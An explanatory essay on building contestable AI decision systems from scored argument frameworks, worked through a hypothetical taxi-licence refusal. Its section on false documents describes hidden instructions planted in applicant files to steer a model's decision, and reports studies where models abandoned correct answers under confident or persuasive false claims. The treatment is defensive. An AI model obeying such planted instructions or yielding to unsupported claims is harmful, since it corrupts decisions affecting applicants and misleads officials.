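System A would help nearly everyone the agency had wronged, but would also renew 1,610 licences it should have refused. System B would make far fewer mistakes in total but would leave 140 people without work. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and elected or accountable officials should make that choice rather than a software supplier. They could also reduce the trade-off by using System A to find replies that deserve attention and having an official read them.

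With 200 wrong refusals in the test, an acceptance rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a bad system, but not to detect a problem that affects only a few people, such as those who write in poor English. The council could test for that separately by rewriting the same valid replies in different styles. It should also give its officials some test files, because the effect of a draft depends on whether they ignore good ones and catch bad ones.

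### False documents and hidden instructions

If replies can change outcomes, some people will cheat. A driver with a real conviction might send an altered passport. A model cannot establish from a photograph alone that the passport is genuine, so the safest check is with whoever issued the document or holds the original record. In Harris's case, an officer could ask the court for the convicted man's date of birth. The council needs to do this only when the document would change the result, so it need not delay every case. It should also be fair about how much proof it demands from the applicant, since it accepted the newspaper article without checking whether it was about the applicant.

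Claims about documents need the same care as the documents themselves. Shapira and colleagues found that most models changed their answers nearly as often when a user merely reported the result of a lookup as when they were given the real result. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models also object less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend. If an applicant writes that the court has confirmed his innocence, the system should record this as his statement until someone has seen the court's letter.

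Honest people can also gain an advantage from good writing. When Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged a model with the most effective wrong argument for each question, chosen from several models' arguments, the share of correct answers it abandoned rose by up to 23.6 percentage points compared with when it faced its own arguments. Any applicant with a chatbot can now produce several drafts and send the best, which is unfair to someone who sends a blunt two-line email with the same evidence. The council could reduce this advantage by having one model list what the person disputes, their reasons and the supporting documents, then giving the judge the list and the documents. The applicant should be able to correct the list before the judge sees it, in case it leaves something out.

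A file can also contain hidden instructions that tell the model what to decide, in text that software reads but a person looking at the page would not notice. Small models are vulnerable even to instructions in plain view, such as the fake official note that Sadhu and colleagues used. The basic protection is to give the model only the text that an officer can see, and to treat all of it as evidence rather than as instructions. The model that reads replies should not be able to change records or send letters. The council can also compare the results from the full reply and from the list of facts and documents, and have an officer look at any case where they differ.

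None of these defences is complete, and they can harm honest applicants. Scanned forms sometimes contain invisible text by accident, so when the software flags one, the council should ask for a clean copy rather than refuse automatically. The audit should include valid replies with odd formatting to check that the filters let them through. The council must also confirm who sent the reply, since a rival driver could write in Harris's name and admit to the assault.

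A lie that changes one decision can affect later ones if the system retrieves past decisions to help with new cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of similar past cases influenced close decisions in four of seven models. Wrong outcomes in the store of past cases carried over into new decisions by a DeepSeek model, and neither of the two instructions the researchers tried removed the influence. The council should therefore keep decisions that depended on a reply out of the store until an official has checked the evidence, and remove any later found to rest on a false document.

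## Deciders built from explicit arguments

When a language model reads Paul Harris's reply and writes a new draft, nobody can see how much weight it gave to his passport. One line of research uses a fixed formula for the final step instead. The model lists the arguments for and against a decision, and the formula calculates a score from them. If someone refutes an argument, the score should change.

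### The arithmetic of an objection

The usual structure is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own, and links show which arguments support or attack others. A rule then combines the base scores and links into a final strength for each argument.

The most common rule is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago and three co-authors published in 2016. The calculation starts with arguments that nothing supports or attacks, whose final strength is their base score. For any other argument, it first combines the strengths of all its supporters into one number, *s*, and those of all its attackers into another, *a*:

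combined strength = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂) … (1 − *v*ₙ)

If there are no supporters or no attackers, that number is 0. The argument's base score, *b*, then moves towards 1 or towards 0:

- if *s* is at least *a*, final strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*)
- if *a* is larger, final strength = *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*)

Suppose "refuse the licence" starts at 0.4, and the council refuses if the final strength is 0.5 or more. The newspaper report supports refusal with a strength of 0.8:

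0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88

Harris replies that the convicted man is another person and encloses his passport. This objection scores 0.9 and attacks the report, whose strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. Refusal then falls to

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.448

and the council renews the licence. Anyone with a calculator can check this, and the council does not need attribution scores to find out what the formula counted.

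The formula also correctly handles the driver who disproves a conviction but has failed an eyesight test. Language models often got this sort of case wrong when researchers withdrew one of two reasons. If the eyesight test supports refusal with a strength of 0.9, refusal scores 0.988 before the driver's reply and 0.945 after it. The council still refuses him, and its record shows that the conviction now has almost no weight.

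### How a sound objection can fail

Harris won partly because refusal started at 0.4. If it had started at a neutral 0.5, his objection would have left it at 0.54 and he would have lost. Even reducing the report's score to 0 would only have brought refusal back to 0.5, which is still enough to refuse him. He would have needed a separate argument for renewal, such as his eleven years of safe driving. The starting score therefore acts as a burden of proof, although it looks like a technical setting.

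The objection's own score matters just as much. With refusal starting at 0.4, Harris's objection needs a score above about 0.79 to succeed. If the system gave his passport 0.75, the refusal's final strength would be 0.52.

Several reports of the same trial create another problem. The table shows the strength of refusal when each report scores 0.8 and each objection scores 0.9.

| Reports of the trial | No reply | Harris's objection attacks one report | It attacks all of them |
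|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With three reports, Harris loses even after answering every one, because each keeps a strength of 0.08 and the formula adds up the remaining strengths as if the reports were independent. To prevent this, the council would have to enter the reports as a single argument.

A sound objection may not change the score. If a court record has a strength of 1, the combined support for refusal is 1 however strong the newspaper report is, so refuting the report has no effect. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) proved in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* that under DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an objection never moves the score in the wrong direction, but this doesn't guarantee that the score moves at all.

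Another rule, quadratic energy, gives the stronger guarantee except at the ends of the scale, and *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) draws the same distinction between the two. Quadratic energy subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get *E*, then moves the base score by a fraction *E*²/(1 + *E*²) of the distance to 1 if *E* is positive, or to 0 if it is negative. Under this rule, Harris's objection lowers the score for refusal from 0.634 to 0.498, so he only just wins. If his objection had scored 0.85, refusal would have scored 0.47 under DF-QuAD and 0.51 under quadratic energy, so his licence would have been renewed under the first rule and refused under the second. Researchers have found that the choice between these rules makes little difference to average accuracy, but it could decide an individual case.

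### Arguments written by a language model

People used to build these frameworks by hand, which is slow. Freedman and colleagues had language models build them for true-or-false claims.

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or answers "N/A" if it can find no convincing one.
2. In a deeper version, it does the same for each of those arguments, which makes seven in all, including the claim.
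3. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100%, that each argument is valid and relevant. These percentages become the base scores.
4. The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
5. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system labels it true if this is above 0.5.

They tested eight models, all of them old by late 2026, on claims about common misconceptions, claims that require several steps of reasoning, and medical claims. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest models, with one argument for and one against each claim.

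| Model and claims | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Model's confidence alone | Arguments, claim starts at model's confidence | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 77 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74 | 72 | 71 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 74 |

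Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning. This is fair for the version that starts from the model's confidence in the claim, but adding the arguments raised accuracy by at most two points over that confidence alone, a gain that could be due to chance. When the method started from a neutral score and relied only on the arguments, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points. Much of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial confidence, which is the only number the listed arguments don't explain.

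Their own example illustrates this with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments added only 0.04. If someone refuted both arguments completely, the claim would return to about 0.71, and the system would still label it true.

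In another example, though, an objection succeeded. A model had wrongly labelled a claim false. A user spotted a fallacy in the argument against the claim and lowered that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the label to true.

### Retrieved passages as arguments

Arguments that a model writes from memory have no source to check. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead uses retrieved passages as the arguments. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the software deletes the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. The claim and these passages all start with a strength of 0.5, and a method called quadratic energy uses the support and contradiction between them to calculate the result.

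The tests of ArgRAG used public health claims, with evidence from Wikipedia, and claims by US presidential candidates, with evidence from Reddit. Given ten passages in the ordinary way, GPT-4.1 mini judged 67% of the health claims and 72% of the political ones correctly. It did better without passages, at 84% and 73%, presumably because poor passages had misled it. With ArgRAG, it reached 90% and 80%. With the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, ArgRAG's lead over using no passages was only 1 to 2 points on health claims and about 4 on political ones.

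This is good evidence that sorting the passages first protects a small model from bad ones, but weaker evidence for the arithmetic. When every passage is irrelevant, ArgRAG uses the model's answer without them, so it avoids the harm that ordinary retrieval does in those cases. The version without passages was also limited to 15 tokens, which left it no room to reason. Current models may be less easily misled, which would leave less for the method to improve.

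ArgRAG would have wrongly accepted the claim that Harris has a conviction for assault, even if the council had added his passport to the retrieved passages. The report supports the claim, the passport contradicts it, and the two contradict each other. Both start with a score of 0.5, so their effects cancel out and the claim's score stays at exactly 0.5, which ArgRAG counts as true. If there were two reports that supported each other, the claim's score would rise to about 0.71.

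Giving all evidence the same starting score is reasonable for anonymous web passages, but not for a passport and a newspaper article about a man of the same name. ArgRAG lets users change a starting score or a label. With one report in the file, an official who raised the passport's starting score to 0.95 would lower the claim's score to about 0.37. In Zhu and colleagues' example about whether coffee improves mental performance, a user who trusts one study less and another more changes both studies' scores, and the claim's score falls from 0.67 to 0.46.

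### Corrections that carry over

Each of these changes affects only one case, so the system could make the same mistake about the next applicant. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built a system called ArgEval to avoid this. It reads the guidelines for a type of decision once and builds a general set of arguments for each option, with conditions for when each argument applies. For each case, a model extracts the facts, and the software removes the arguments whose conditions the case does not meet.

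They tested ArgEval on nine treatments for an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients. With plain prompting, two open models matched a specialist's rules for 88% and 86% of the recommendations. An adaptation of Freedman and colleagues' method scored between 82% and 87%. ArgEval's best versions scored 85% and 88%, but its worst scored 44% and 63%, depending on settings such as whether the model also chose the starting score for each treatment. A mistake in ArgEval's general arguments affects every patient.

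The same property makes corrections powerful. To correct the treatment ranking that a middling version of ArgEval had got wrong for one patient, the researchers adjusted the scores of the arguments about one kind of radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts about surgery. The share of matches across all the patients rose from 80% to 88%. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this gain. The researchers deliberately moved the radiotherapy to just below 0.5, and a treatment at 0.49 counts as a match whether the rules label it "not recommended" or "maybe recommended". But the ranking of treatments also improved, so the scoring does not account for the whole gain.

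This is close to what Robodebt lacked, where each successful reply corrected one person's debt and left the method unchanged. It also means a bad correction can do more harm. If the council gave less weight to all newspaper reports because one had misled it about Harris, it might renew the licences of drivers with real convictions. An official should test a general change on old cases before adopting it.

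The surgery mistake arose before any argument applied. ArgEval had correctly listed when surgery is unsuitable, but the model failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, met those conditions. The mistake about Harris was of the same kind. If the model extracts "convicted of assault in 2019" as a fact about the applicant, sensible arguments will lead to refusal.

### Finding which link to change

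The newspaper report is accurate, so giving it a low score would be odd. The error is in linking it to the applicant. Some frameworks can represent this by giving each link between arguments a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplying an argument's strength by that weight before passing it to the next argument. The base score then measures how far to believe an argument, and the weight measures how relevant it is to the next one.

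Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, studied how to find weights that produce a desired result. They first worked out which results are possible. An argument is strongest when every supporting link has a weight of 1 and every attacking link has a weight of 0. It is weakest when its direct attackers have full weight and are themselves as strong as possible, and its direct supporters have no weight. They proved that, if the arguments do not form a loop, each strength in between can be reached with some set of weights. In Harris's case, the strength of refusal can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.88.

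The software then searches for suitable weights.

1. It raises one weight by 0.00001, recalculates the result and divides the change in the result by 0.00001. This gives the gradient, or how sensitive the result is to that link.
2. It does the same for every other link.
3. It moves all the weights in the helpful direction, the most influential ones furthest, and keeps them between 0 and 1.
4. It repeats this until the result is within 0.01 of the target, or gives up after 1,000 rounds and tries a different starting point.

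Suppose the system gives Harris's objection a strength of 0.9 but gives the link from the objection to the report a weight of only 0.5, perhaps because the scan of his passport is blurred. The link from the report to refusal has a weight of 1. The report then has a strength of 0.44, and refusal has a strength of 0.664. Raising the weight of the first link by 0.1 would lower refusal by about 0.043, while cutting the weight of the second by 0.1 would lower it by about 0.026. Harris would learn that sending a clearer copy of his passport would help him most.

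To reach 0.45, the council could raise the objection's weight to about 0.995, cut the report's to about 0.19, or do some of each. The method finds weights that produce the desired score, but it cannot establish whether the change is justified. An official who wanted to refuse Harris could use the same software to find weights that lead to a refusal. The method is better suited to identifying which link to contest than to setting the weights.

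In tests, the software always reached its target, usually in a fraction of a second. But Yin and colleagues used randomly generated frameworks and chose targets halfway between the minimum and maximum, so they knew a solution existed. Real applicants may want a result that no weights can produce. This seems to happen in the paper's own example, where a user wants to lower a film's rating from 0.827 to 0.3. Removing the most influential link lowers it only to 0.802, and the other links matter less.

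### Who sets the scores

All these calculations depend on numbers and labels, which in the systems above come mostly from a language model. A model that gives way to a confident but empty reply, as many did in the experiments on rebuttals, may also give that reply a high score. Even a correct calculation would then carry the mistake into the decision. A wrong label can also remove a good objection altogether. If ArgRAG's model labelled Harris's passport irrelevant because it does not mention a conviction, the software would delete it before calculating anything.

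Researchers know that the scores are a weak point. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies such frameworks to online debates, calls the choice of initial strengths critical but underexplored, and notes that most earlier work used small, hand-built frameworks. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their equal starting scores with the search engine's relevance scores, accuracy fell. This is unsurprising, because a search engine would score the article about the other Paul Harris highly.

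Letting the affected person choose the scores would not work either. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public prototype in which users can change each argument's score with a slider, add their own arguments and upload documents. This is useful for exploring a question, but every applicant for a taxi licence would set the score for "refuse" to 0. Someone else has to judge whether the passport deserves 0.9 or 0.6, and an official without a formula would have to make the same judgment.

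The formula also shows only how the listed arguments produced the score. If the model has read the newspaper article, the article may lead it to give Harris's good driving record a lower score, and no link would show this. The council could reduce the risk by having the model score each argument in a separate session, with only the documents relevant to that argument.

Still, the dispute becomes narrower. Harris can ask why his passport scored 0.6, and a tribunal can answer that more easily than it can work out why a model wrote a particular draft. He would also have learned from one sentence in the list of arguments that the council believed he had a conviction. A council could go further and have officials set in advance the starting score for refusal, the threshold and the scores for common kinds of evidence. It might decide that a passport with a different date of birth from the court's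 record gets at least 0.95. Officials would need to be able to depart from these scores in unusual cases, but would have to give a reason.

### Argument-based advice in the Dutch police

No one appears to be using quantitative frameworks built by language models to decide real cases yet. The closest system in public use is a Dutch police tool for people who think an online seller has cheated them. The Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, a Dutch government web page, dates it to September 2019. The police receive about 40,000 such complaints a year, according to *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*, by Odekerken, Borg and Bex.

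The tool uses argument logic, without a large language model. It extracts basic facts from the person's account, such as whether they paid, and asks them to confirm these. If it lacks the information to determine whether the case could be fraud, it asks further questions, and it can explain which legal rule led to a question. Finally, it advises the person to file a report or do something else, such as seek legal advice, but they can file a report whatever it recommends.

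A licensing office should copy the Dutch tool's request to confirm the facts. Asking "You were convicted of assault in 2019. Is this correct?" would have stopped the mistake about Harris before the system weighed any arguments. The comparison is otherwise weaker, because the Dutch tool uses information that people report themselves and takes nothing away from them.

Researchers tested people's reactions to a mock version of this tool in two survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that people trusted a recommendation more, and were more likely to follow it, when it came with an explanation of any kind. This is slightly worrying if explanations are meant to help people object. According to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the research, all participants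 saw the same recommendation, so the experiments could not test whether an explanation helped them tell good advice from bad.

Some evidence suggests that people can follow the structure of these arguments. In *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), 49 of 61 participants gave mostly coherent answers about which arguments in a network to accept. But those arguments had no scores, and the participants had nothing at stake. Freedman and colleagues and the ArgEval paper both left tests with people to future work. A useful test would show people a wrong decision about themselves, give some the scored arguments and others an ordinary written explanation, and count how many in each group found the mistake and got it corrected.
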